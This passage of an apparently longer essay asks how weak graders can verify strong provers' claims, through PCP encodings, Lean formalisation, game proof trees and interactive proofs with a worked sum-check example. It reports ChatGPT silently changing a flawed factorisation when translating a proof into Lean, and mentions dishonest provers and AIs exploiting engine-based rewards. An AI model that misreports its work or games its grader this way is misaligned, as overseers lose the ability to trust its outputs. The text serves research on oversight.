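The encodings differ in four of their eight entries. However long the strings are, a difference of even one bit changes exactly half of the entries, so checking one random entry reveals the difference half the time.

A dishonest prover might fill in a table that doesn't encode any string, so the checker picks two random sets of positions and compares their entries with the entry for the positions in exactly one of the sets. In the first row, the entries for {1, 2} and {2, 3} are both 1. Position 2 cancels when they are added, so the entry for {1, 3} must be 0, and it is. A table that nearly always passes this test agrees almost everywhere with a genuine encoding.

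The checker also has to test whether the string obeys the rules of the proof. Suppose the rules are "positions 1 and 3 contain an even number of ones" and "positions 2 and 3 contain an odd number". The checker tosses a coin for each rule to decide whether to include it, then adds up the included rules. The sum is also a rule about one set of positions, so the checker can test it with very few look-ups. The string 100 breaks both rules. The checker catches this if it includes exactly one of them, but not if it includes neither, or if it includes both and the two errors cancel. In general, if a string breaks any of the rules, exactly half of the selections reveal it, even when there are a million rules and the string breaks only one.

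Logical rules are more complicated than these and need a second table, which covers products of pairs of bits. The main drawback of this encoding is its size, since a string of 100 bits needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries in the first table. The PCP theorem achieves the same effect with an encoding of polynomial length, which uses polynomials instead of odd and even counts. In Irit Dinur's 2007 version, the proof grows only by a factor of a fixed power of the logarithm of its length.

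The theorem still requires the prover to find and write out the whole ordinary proof, then produce the even longer encoding. The encoding must be fixed before the checker chooses where to look, since otherwise the prover could adapt the entries to the questions. The checker still has to read the claim itself. If a claim has no short proof, re-encoding doesn't give it one. In an interactive proof, the prover can convince a checker that a formula has no satisfying assignments by answering random questions, without writing out the long text.

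The original proof must also be formal, because the encoding only works if every rule is an exact condition on the symbols of the text. A step such as "this plan is clearly safer" has no such condition, so the encoding can't be applied to an argument in ordinary prose, and a grader who samples the argument's steps can miss a single bad one.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

It has become much easier to write completely formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that followed in November has 17.4 million lines, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently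 proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

Only a program can check that many lines, and these programs have become very reliable. After AI agents found bugs in Lean's proof checker, its developers added another checker with a formal proof of consistency. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that the new checker takes about 100 seconds on eight threads to check Lean's whole mathematical library. Its creator, Breitner (2026), describes in *Riemann con leche* how mathematicians turned to it when the Riemann proof appeared.

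The checker confirms only that the lines prove the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who works with Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement too weak can go unnoticed, because the proof still goes through.

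How much a person has to read varies a great deal. For the Pythagorean triples problem, they have to read the 19-line program that Heule and colleagues used to write the formula. For a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, they have to read about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, according to Xena, which reports no known case of anyone carefully checking all of those for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. About 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) identifies such mismatches, not bugs in Lean, as the issue.

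A correct formal proof also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², without mentioning the change, and the result passed the check. A grader that scored written reasoning by whether its Lean translation passes would give the faulty step full marks.

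The same gap exists in research papers. Bastounis and colleagues found that an estimate in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations requires control of four extra derivatives, whereas the closest Lean version requires five. They say the Lean code doesn't confirm that step, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement of the ETH refutation expresses the intended result, except that its bound is weaker. Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one, according to a passage from its paper quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

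## A winning move in a two-player game, whose justification is a whole tree of replies

A formula is satisfiable if there is an assignment that makes it true, and unsatisfiable if every assignment makes it false. The claim that a chess move wins combines both kinds of statement. White can force mate in three if there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is a White move such that, for every Black reply, there is a White move that gives mate. Logicians call "there is" and "for every" quantifiers, and in a forced win the two alternate.

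The same pattern appears in a much simpler game, which Demaine and Hearn, in *Constraint Logic*, call the formula game. Two players take turns giving values to the variables of a formula, in a fixed order. The first player wins if the finished assignment satisfies every clause, and the second player wins if it breaks one. Here is an example with three variables:

1. x₁ is true, or x₂ is true.
2. x₂ is true, or x₃ is true.
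3. x₂ is false, or x₃ is false.

The first player sets x₁, the second player sets x₂, and the first player sets x₃.

| First player sets x₁ | Second player sets x₂ | Value of x₃ that wins for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | false |
| true | false | true |
| false | true | false |
| false | false | none, because clause 1 is already broken |

Setting x₁ to true wins, because the first player then has a winning value for x₃ whichever value the second player gives x₂. Setting x₁ to false loses if the second player sets x₂ to false. The order of the quantifiers also matters, because if the first player had to choose x₃ before seeing x₂, the second player could set x₂ to the same value and break clause 2 or clause 3.

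### From a line of play to a strategy

A prover who wrongly claims that setting x₁ to false wins can still show a line of play in which the first player wins. If x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false, all three clauses hold. This line is a complete certificate that the formula is satisfiable, but it doesn't show that the first player can force a win, because the second player could have set x₂ to false. A sample line given in support of a chess move has the same weakness.

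A full justification has to cover every reply. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers* (Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, 2012) defines a proof tree as a part of the game tree that starts at the given position. It contains at least one move wherever the winning side is to play and every legal move wherever the opponent is to play, and all its final positions are wins. A proof tree is therefore a complete winning strategy. In the example, the proof tree has two lines, one for each value of x₂.

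Like a resolution proof, a proof tree can be very long, but a grader can check each part separately. The grader confirms that the chosen move is legal at each position where the winning player moves, that the list of replies is complete at each position where the opponent moves, and that each line ends in a win. The grader has to check the whole tree, because a single reply that the prover left out could refute the move.

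Suppose each player always has 30 legal moves and the game lasts ten half-moves, five by each side. The full tree has 30¹⁰ lines, about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. A strategy needs only one move at each of the winning side's turns, so it branches only at the opponent's five turns and has 30⁵ = 24.3 million lines. A grader who read one line per second without a break would need 281 days. The strategy still grows exponentially with the length of the game, since each further pair of half-moves multiplies the number of lines by 30. For forty half-moves it has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines.

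Finding the strategy may take little more work than writing it down. Chess programs traditionally use alpha-beta search, which skips moves that can't affect the result. With b moves per position and d half-moves, the tree has about bᵈ positions. In the best case, when the program tries the best move first at every turn, alpha-beta search examines only about the square root of that number, as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) explain in *Checkers Is Solved*. That is roughly the size of a strategy, so a grader who reads the whole strategy does about as much work as the prover did to find it.

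A prover can also describe a strategy more briefly. In the example, "set x₁ to true, then give x₃ the opposite value to x₂" covers both lines. A chess engine is a short description of a strategy with far too many lines to list. But the grader still has to confirm that the strategy beats every possible sequence of replies. If the game has polynomial length and a program picks the strategy's moves in polynomial time, a single lost game is a short proof that the program fails. The claim that the program always wins is therefore in coNP, and nobody knows of short certificates for such claims in general.

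### What would follow if every forced win had a short certificate

If every forced win in the formula game had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE. This follows from a 1973 result by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer, who showed that deciding who wins the formula game is PSPACE-complete. This means the problem is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time procedure can translate any other problem in PSPACE into it.

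The translation turns a long computation into a short argument between two players. A program that uses m bits of memory, including its place in the code, has at most 2ᵐ different states. It therefore either stops within 2ᵐ steps or repeats a state and runs for ever. The first player claims that the program gets from its starting state to the answer "yes" within 2ᵐ steps, and the game goes as follows:

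1. The first player writes down the state that the program supposedly reaches halfway.
2. The second player picks the first or the second half to dispute.
3. The first player writes down the midpoint of that half, and the two continue in this way for m rounds.
4. The remaining claim concerns a single step of the program, and a formula of polynomial length expresses whether that step is correct.

If the original claim is true, the first player can win by always giving the true midpoint. If it is false, at least one of the two halves is false for any midpoint, so the second player can win by picking a false half each time. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, the game takes only 100 rounds. The players write down states by setting variables, so the contest is a formula game.

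Suppose every forced win in the formula game had a short certificate, and the checker never accepted a false one. A prover could then prove a "yes" answer to any question in PSPACE by translating the question into a formula game and supplying the certificate for the first player's win. Every problem in PSPACE would therefore be in NP, and since NP lies inside PSPACE, the two classes would be equal. Unsatisfiable formulas would also have short certificates, because coNP lies inside PSPACE too.

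Conversely, if NP equals PSPACE, every forced win in a game of polynomial length has a short certificate, provided a program can check the rules in polynomial time. Almost all complexity theorists expect NP and PSPACE to differ, so they expect some forced wins to have no short certificate in any format. These wins would occur at some positions in the general game, but this reasoning does not identify which ones.

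Deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete even for positions in which the winning side has exactly one winning move at every turn, a condition that composers of chess problems usually impose. Aida, Crasmaru and colleagues prove this in *Games With Uniqueness Properties* by adding a rule to an arbitrary game. The legal moves in each position have a fixed order, and if a player makes any move but the first, the opponent may undo it, swap sides and play an earlier one. The only winning choice is then the first winning move in the order, because after any later move the opponent could swap sides and play that one. The new game has the same winner from every original position and lasts at most three times as long, so deciding who wins it is no easier in general.

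### Hex, chess and Go on boards of any size

Researchers have classified many familiar games in the same way. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The results below are for boards of any size.

| Game | Limit on the length of play | Deciding the winner is complete for | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula game | one turn per variable | PSPACE | 1973 |
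| Hex on an arbitrary network of points | one turn per point | PSPACE | 1976 |
| Hex on the usual kind of board | one turn per cell | PSPACE | 1981 |
| Chess | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME | 1981 |
| Go under Japanese rules | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME | 1983 |
| Checkers | no polynomial limit | EXPTIME | 1984 |

Shimon Even and Robert Tarjan proved the first Hex result, and Stefan Reisch proved the second. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved the result for chess, and J. M. Robson proved the results for Go and checkers. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of some polynomial, and it contains PSPACE.

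The PSPACE results imply that, as with the formula game, NP would equal PSPACE if every winning Hex position had a short certificate. The results don't prove that Hex is hard, because nobody has ruled out that P equals PSPACE.

The EXPTIME results are stronger because complexity theorists have known since 1965 that P and EXPTIME differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm decides generalised chess. But this doesn't rule out short certificates, because nobody has proved that NP and EXPTIME differ. If every forced win in generalised chess had a short, easily checked certificate, NP would equal EXPTIME, and P ≠ NP would follow. No polynomial-time algorithm could then find all the certificates.

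Long play can make a game hard even without an opponent. Demaine and Hearn give the example of sliding-block puzzles, in which a player moves blocks around a box to free one of them. A solution may have exponentially many moves, so it isn't always a short certificate. These puzzles are PSPACE-complete. Puzzles in which each move uses something up, such as peg solitaire, have short solutions and are in NP.

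A winning move in generalised chess is hard to check because the opponent has many replies and lines of play can be exponentially long. According to Aida and colleagues, generalised chess and Go become PSPACE-complete if the rules limit play to polynomial length.

### Short reasons in Nim, Sprouts and Hex

Some games that seem to need a deep search have winning moves with very short justifications. In one game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player wins by taking one, leaving 20. Whatever number k the opponent then takes, the first player takes 4 − k. This leaves a multiple of four after each of the first player's turns, until the first player takes the last counter.

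In Nim there are several heaps, and a player removes any number of objects from a single heap. Again, whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1. The justification is to write the new heaps in binary and count the ones in each column:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
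| Number of ones in the column | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Every column has an even count. Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that a player wins by always leaving such a position. The proof has three parts:

- Any move from an even position changes at least one digit of one heap, which makes at least one column odd.
- From a position with an odd column, the player to move can make all the columns even again. The player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap with a 1 in it, and flips that heap's digits in all the odd columns. The heap gets smaller, because its leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the move is legal.
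- The final position, in which all the heaps are empty, is even. The player who always leaves even positions is therefore the one who takes the last object.

Before the move, only the twos column had an odd number of 1s, and only the heap of 3 had a 1 in that column, so reducing that heap to 1 was the only winning move. The same check works for heaps whose sizes have 300 digits, although nobody could write out a strategy for them line by line.

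An AI could have found the move from 3 to 1 by working through every reply, without noticing the rule. So a move found by deep search may still have a short reason behind it.

Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy extended Bouton's rule in the 1930s. Their theorem covers games in which both players always have the same moves and a player who can't move loses. Every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, whose size is the position's Grundy number. This is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. If a position consists of independent parts, the players can combine the parts' Grundy numbers in binary, as in Nim. But finding those numbers may take an enormous search.

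In Sprouts, two players start with n spots on paper and take turns connecting them with curves that must not cross, adding a new spot on each curve. No spot may have more than three curve ends. The Sprouts Conjecture of 1991 states that the first player wins exactly when n leaves a remainder of 3, 4 or 5 when divided by 6. Čížek, Balko and Schmid (2025), in *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond*, confirmed it for 42 more starting positions, the hardest of which took 24 days on 512 processor cores. If someone proves the conjecture, a single division will be enough to determine the winner, but until then the only known proofs for large n are records of huge searches.

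A short proof of who wins a game need not reveal a winning move. In Hex, for example, the first player can force a win from the empty board. A filled board always has exactly one winner, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow the second player's strategy, placing another stone anywhere whenever the strategy called for a cell already taken. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win, a contradiction. The argument works for every board size, but Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody knows the winning strategy for large boards. A grader could therefore verify in a minute that the first player wins, but still have no way to verify that a particular opening move wins.

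### How large the justifications are for solved games

Researchers distinguish three ways of solving a game. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play from the starting position, as with Hex. It is weakly solved if they also have a strategy that achieves this result, and strongly solved if they know the result for every position. The solutions of several popular games show roughly how long such justifications are in practice.

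| Game | Number of positions | Search effort | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, 8 by 8 (weakly solved) | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 10¹⁴ positions, plus the endgame database | a tree of 10⁷ positions and a database of 237 gigabytes |
| Othello, 8 by 8 (weakly solved) | about 10²⁸ | about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions | results for 1.5 billion positions |
| Chess with seven pieces (strongly solved) | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | every position | 18.4 terabytes |

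Checkers is a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues worked on the proof, with interruptions, from 1989 to 2007. They first computed a database of all 39 trillion positions with at most ten pieces, working backwards from the end of the game. A program then searched forwards from the opening until every line it needed reached the database. The smallest tree that proves the draw has 3.3 million positions, not counting the searches that connect the ends of its lines to the database. Storing those as well would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the program repeats a search, which takes about two minutes, whenever a user asks about a line. If all 3.3 million positions needed such a search, a single computer of that period would take about twelve years to check the proof.

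Othello is also a draw. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) reduced the problem to about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and used Edax, an existing Othello program, to solve each one. Much of the effort went into positions that Edax quickly estimated to be clear wins for one side. Takizawa concludes that a solver can't skip positions just because the estimated advantage is large. A grader who accepts a move because the resulting position "looks winning" skips this work.

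Only endgames have complete solutions in chess. *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess website Lichess, describes tables that cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions with seven pieces. In one of them, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. A second Lichess post, *Op1*, announces another 63 tebibytes of tables for a large part of the eight-piece endgames. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues tried three other ways of storing such tables in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, but the existing Syzygy format remained the most compact. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes neural networks that researchers built by hand to play a series of games. The researchers had the complete solution for two chess endgames, but their method failed to compress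 it into a circuit that a person could derive.

A table is much smaller than a tree because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Othello has about 10⁵⁸ possible games but only about 10²⁸ positions. A grader can also check each entry in a table against the positions one move away, if each entry gives the number of moves to the win. "Win in five half-moves" is correct if some move leads to a position marked "loss in four" for the opponent, and "loss in four" is correct if every move leads to a win for the opponent in at most three. Without the numbers, these checks can miss an error, because two positions that lead back to each other could each count as proof that the other is won. The checkers database stores only wins, losses and draws, so these checks would not be enough to verify it.

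#### How proof-number search finds small proofs

Most of these solvers don't examine moves in a fixed order. Victor Allis and others developed proof-number search in 1994 to find small proof trees. The program gives each position a proof number, the minimum number of unresolved positions it must still prove won to prove this one won. The number is 0 for a won position and infinity for a lost one, and it starts at 1 for a new position. When the winning side is to move, one good move is enough, so the program takes the smallest proof number among the moves. When the opponent is to move, it adds the proof numbers of all the replies.

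Suppose one candidate move leaves the opponent 30 legal replies, and another gives check and leaves only two. The proof numbers are 30 and 2, so the program examines the check first. A second set of numbers, calculated the opposite way, measures how close the program is to proving that the position is not won. The program therefore tends to search forcing lines first, and these can be very deep and still have small proofs. Kishimoto and colleagues report that programs of this type have found mates of more than a thousand moves in shogi, the Japanese form of chess. The number of half-moves is a poor guide to the length of a justification, because a deep win that leaves the opponent almost no choice can have a shorter justification than a shallow win with thirty replies at each turn.

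#### When a solution depends on the rules and the solver

Go is harder to solve because some rule sets forbid recreating any earlier board position. The legal moves then depend on the whole history of the game, so a solver can't simply reuse its result when it reaches the same position by another route. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, proved that reuse is still safe if, roughly, the new route contains none of the board positions that the winner creates in the stored proof. On a 3-by-7 board, this reduced the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

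Their results also show that a justification can depend on small details of the rules. On a 4 by 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule but by only 12 under the stricter one. Kharma and Schintke replayed the published best line under the stricter rule and found where White has a better move.

They released their solver but not a proof that someone could check without it. The proofs depend on the history of the game, so nobody yet knows how to write them as independent certificates. To confirm a value, a reader has to run the search again.

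In a resolution proof, one false line can make the conclusion worthless. Accidental errors in game trees seem to do less damage, because a player often has another good move. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a wrong value 40 half-moves from the start would almost certainly not change the result for checkers. Kharma and Schintke tested this by deliberately corrupting their solver. They reversed the winner of a stored result 28,623 times, and only one reversal changed the final answer. These reversals were random, however, and a dishonest prover would choose one that changes the answer.

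### Whether complexity classes apply to an 8 by 8 board

Results about ever larger boards imply nothing about ordinary chess, because one huge table of answers would solve it. Nobody has proved that a given winning position in ordinary chess lacks a justification that fits on one page.

One can in principle prove that a problem is hard at a fixed size. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed in 1974 that any circuit that correctly decides every formula of up to 610 symbols in a certain logic needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Nobody has proved anything comparable for chess, checkers or Go.

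Claims about real boards therefore rest on counting and measurement. The count of 24.3 million lines applies directly to a position on an 8 by 8 board with 30 replies at each turn. The measurements show that the growth predicted for large boards already appears on small ones. Kharma and Schintke found that, on Go boards with at least two rows, the search effort grows about tenfold for every two or three points added. A 5 by 5 board took 16 minutes on six processor threads. They estimate that a 6 by 6 board, which has 36 points compared with 361 on the standard board, would need at least 10¹⁴ search steps, or about 50 days on a machine with 192 threads.

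These measurements give only upper limits on the length of the shortest justification, since a cleverer argument could be much shorter. The length also depends heavily on the game. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5 by 5 board with the usual kinds of pieces is a draw, and the proof is short enough for a person to check in full. The paper contrasts this with the checkers proof, which no person could read through.

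The complexity classes give a grader reason not to expect a general method for writing short justifications of winning moves. Whether a particular move has a short justification depends on the position.

### What a local grader can do with a single move

Suppose an AI writes "this knight move wins" and the grader, a weaker player, asks for the strategy. For a mate in three with 30 replies at each of the opponent's two turns, the strategy has at most 900 lines, which a program can check immediately and a patient person could check in a day. A line can stop early if it reaches a position in the grader's endgame table, as lines did in the checkers proof. For a win that takes twenty moves, the strategy is usually too long to write down. An AI can instead prove such a win by answering random questions about the game, but this requires a much more powerful prover.

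A second option is to let the AI play the position out against an opponent. This tests only one line of the tree, and how strong the evidence is depends on the opponent. If only one of the 24.3 million sequences of replies in the earlier example refutes the move, an opponent who plays at random has one chance in 24.3 million of finding it. A strong opponent is much more likely to find it, which is the idea behind debate between two AIs. But even if the AI loses, the original move may still have been winning, because the AI may have made its mistake later.

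The remaining option is to trust a player or program with a good record. Kishimoto and colleagues write that a solver has to choose a move that is provably best, while a tournament program needs only one that is "probably best". Most chess advice offers moves that are probably best, and it is usually good. A developer who trains a language model on chess reasoning and scores its moves with a strong engine also relies on the engine's record.

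Solved games show where such records are unreliable. Human experts considered one checkers opening a win for Black, and preliminary analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues supported this view. Schaeffer's team therefore avoided that opening and proved seven others, although it would have been enough for the proof that checkers is a draw. Takizawa suspects large systematic errors in Edax's estimates, especially in positions that rarely occur in real games. The minichess researchers, who used the chess engine Stockfish, found positions in the perfect openings that it misjudged. An engine's record mostly reflects positions that arise in normal play, so it may be a poor guide to the positions that an AI reaches when developers reward it for high scores from the engine.

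## One prover questioned at random, who can prove who wins a game

A grader who can't read a complete winning strategy or rely on the player's record can ask questions instead. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a strong, untrusted prover and chooses some of the questions at random. The verifier can then establish who wins any game of polynomial length, even if nobody could write down the winning strategy.

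Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar model in the same year. The verifier is a polynomial-time program that can toss coins, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. They exchange a polynomial number of messages about a claim, after which the verifier accepts or rejects it. The protocol must meet two conditions:

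- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover, who follows the protocol, can get the verifier to accept it. In the protocols below, this always works.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts it only with a small probability, whatever the prover does.

Suppose two balls look identical to a colour-blind grader, and the prover says that one is red and the other green. A written description of the colours would not help the grader, who instead takes the balls behind a screen, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them back and asks the prover whether they were swapped. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls have the same colour, the prover can only guess, and the chance of ten correct guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024.

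The example needs both interaction and randomness. If the prover can predict every question, it can write out the whole conversation in advance, and the resulting text is an ordinary certificate. Interaction without randomness therefore covers only the problems in NP. Most complexity theorists expect that a verifier who tosses coins while reading a fixed text can't check much beyond NP either. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) describes the ordinary certificate as the special case in which the prover sends one message and the verifier has no doubt left.

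### Counting solutions with the sum-check protocol

In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. If that number is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable, so short certificates for such counts would make NP equal to coNP. Their method, the sum-check protocol, is easiest to follow on a small formula with two clauses:

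1. x₁ is true, or x₂ is true.
2. x₁ is false, or x₃ is true.

Four of the eight assignments satisfy it. If x₁ is false, x₂ must be true and x₃ can have either value. If x₁ is true, x₃ must be true and x₂ can have either value.

The first step, arithmetization, turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. A clause fails only if all its alternatives fail, so the first clause becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) and the second becomes 1 − x₁(1 − x₃). Each expression equals 1 if its clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Their product, g(x₁, x₂, x₃), is therefore 1 for the four satisfying assignments and 0 for the other four, so its sum over all eight is 4.

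The formula only makes sense for true and false, but g also has a value when x₁ is 5, and the protocol relies on such values. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers with the same remainder after division by 101 are treated as equal. For example, −18 is the same as 83. Because 101 is prime, two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d, agree at no more than d of the 101 possible values. The modulus is also larger than 8, so no two possible counts have the same remainder.

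An honest prover who claims that the sum is 4 proves it as follows:

1. The prover replaces x₁ with an unknown T, adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, 2 + T − T². The verifier checks that its values at T = 0 and T = 1 add up to the claim: 2 + 2 = 4. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5. At T = 5 the polynomial equals −18, or 83, so the prover is now committed to a sum of 83 for x₁ = 5.
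2. The prover keeps x₁ = 5, leaves x₂ open and adds up over x₃. The result is −15 + 12T. Its values at 0 and 1 are −15 and −3, which add up to −18 as required. The verifier picks 7, where the polynomial equals 69.
3. With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 7, the prover sends 92 − 14T. Its values at 0 and 1 are 92 and 78, which add up to 170, or 69. The verifier picks 3, where the polynomial equals 50.
4. Nothing is left to add up. The verifier computes g(5, 7, 3) from the formula. The first clause gives −23 and the second gives 11, and their product is −253, which is the same as 50. The verifier accepts.

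Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, from eight to four, then two, then one. The verifier only has to compute that last term.

### Why a false count rarely survives

Now suppose the prover claims that the formula has five solutions. It can't send the true polynomial in the first round, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different one whose values add up to 5. Here is one of its best attempts, with the same random numbers as before:

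| Round | True polynomial | Cheat's polynomial | Where they agree | Random number | True value | Cheat's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + T − T² | 2 + 3T − 2T² | 0 and 2 | 5 | 83 | 68 |
| 2 | −15 + 12T | −15 − 3T | 0 | 7 | 69 | 65 |
| 3 | 92 − 14T | 92 − 18T | 0 | 3 | 50 | 38 |

The verifier computes g(5, 7, 3) = 50, compares it with 38 and rejects.

Since x₁ appears in two clauses, the true polynomial in the first round has degree at most 2, and the verifier rejects anything of higher degree. The cheat's polynomial therefore agrees with the true one at no more than two values. If the verifier picks one of them, the cheat's next claim is true, and the cheat can succeed by answering honestly from then on. The chance of this is at most 2/101. Otherwise the next claim is also false, and the cheat must send another wrong polynomial. In the second and third rounds the degree is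 at most 1, since x₂ and x₃ each appear in only one clause, so the chance of a lucky pick is at most 1/101 each time. A cheat who is never lucky ends up claiming a false value for g at a single point, which the verifier can check by computing g there.

The cheat's total chance of success is at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101, or about 4 per cent. Five independent runs reduce it to less than one in ten million. The cheat's computing power makes no difference, because the bound depends only on how often two different polynomials can agree.

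A larger prime also reduces the error. For formulas with three alternatives per clause, the error is at most three times the number of clauses divided by the prime (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026, *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT*). The prime must exceed 2ⁿ for n variables, so for a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the error is below 10⁻²⁶. The prover sends at most 1,390 numbers of about 31 digits each, while a resolution proof that such a formula is unsatisfiable may have up to about 10³⁰ lines.

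Other claims that something doesn't exist translate into claims that a formula has no solutions. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the example of a network with no Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once. The verifier can confirm this without going through the possible routes.

### From counting to forced wins

With a few changes, the same protocol can prove who wins the formula game. The clauses in the earlier three-variable example are "x₁ or x₂", "x₂ or x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃". The first player can force a win if there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃ that satisfies all three clauses.

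In sum-check, the verifier adds the values of a polynomial at 0 and 1. For the game, it combines the two values, a and b, according to the quantifier. For "for every", it uses the product ab, which is 1 only if both are 1, and for "there is", it uses a + b − ab, which is 0 only if both are 0. Applying these rules to all the variables gives 1 if the first player can force a win and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying two polynomials adds their degrees, so each quantifier can double the degree in the remaining variables. After 40 quantifiers, a message could have about a trillion coefficients. The protocol prevents this with an extra step that replaces a polynomial with the straight line through its values at 0 and 1. These are the only two values that matter for the game, and powers of a variable make no difference there, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. To prove this was done correctly, the prover sends the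 polynomial from before the replacement. The verifier works out the line from the values at 0 and 1, checks it against the current claim, and picks a new random number for the same variable.

Here is the complete proof that the first player wins, again modulo 101. The prover starts by claiming that the whole expression equals 1.

| Step | Prover's polynomial | Verifier's check | Random choice | New claim |
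|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is x₁ | T | 0 + 1 − 0 × 1 = 1 | x₁ = 5 | 5 |
| For every x₂ | 5 − 4T | 5 × 1 = 5 | x₂ = 7 | −23 |
| Reduction of x₂ | 5 − 29T + 65T² − 56T³ + 16T⁴ | the line from 5 at T = 0 to 1 at T = 1 has the value −23 at T = 7 | x₂ = 2 | 15 |
| There is x₃ | −6 + 15T − 6T² | −6 + 3 − (−6 × 3) = 15 | x₃ = 4 | −42 |

At the end, the verifier evaluates the three clauses at x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 4. Their values are −3, −2 and −7, whose product is −42, so the verifier accepts.

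After each quantifier, the full protocol also applies the reduction to every other variable that is still open, although this example needs it only once. The number of rounds grows roughly as the square of the number of variables. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (2026) describes a version in which every polynomial has degree at most two, so each message contains only three numbers. The winning strategy in the earlier game of forty half-moves has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines. If a formula with 1,000 variables describes that game, the proof takes only about half a million short messages.

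Adi Shamir used this approach to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs. Shamir kept the degrees low by rewriting the formula, and Alexander Shen then simplified the proof by introducing the reduction step. Every problem in PSPACE translates into the formula game, so a prover can convince a weak verifier of any "yes" answer in PSPACE. For example, it can prove that a player has a forced win in Hex, on a board of any size, without showing the verifier the strategy. Swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in PSPACE gives another problem in PSPACE, so a prover can also show that a move does not win, or that a first step in solving a 3-SAT formula cannot lead to a solution.

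Interactive proofs with one prover exist only for problems in PSPACE. A program with a polynomial amount of memory can work through all possible conversations, one at a time, and calculate the best possible prover's chance of success. Generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, so if all its forced wins had interactive proofs of this kind, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

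### What the prover and the verifier pay

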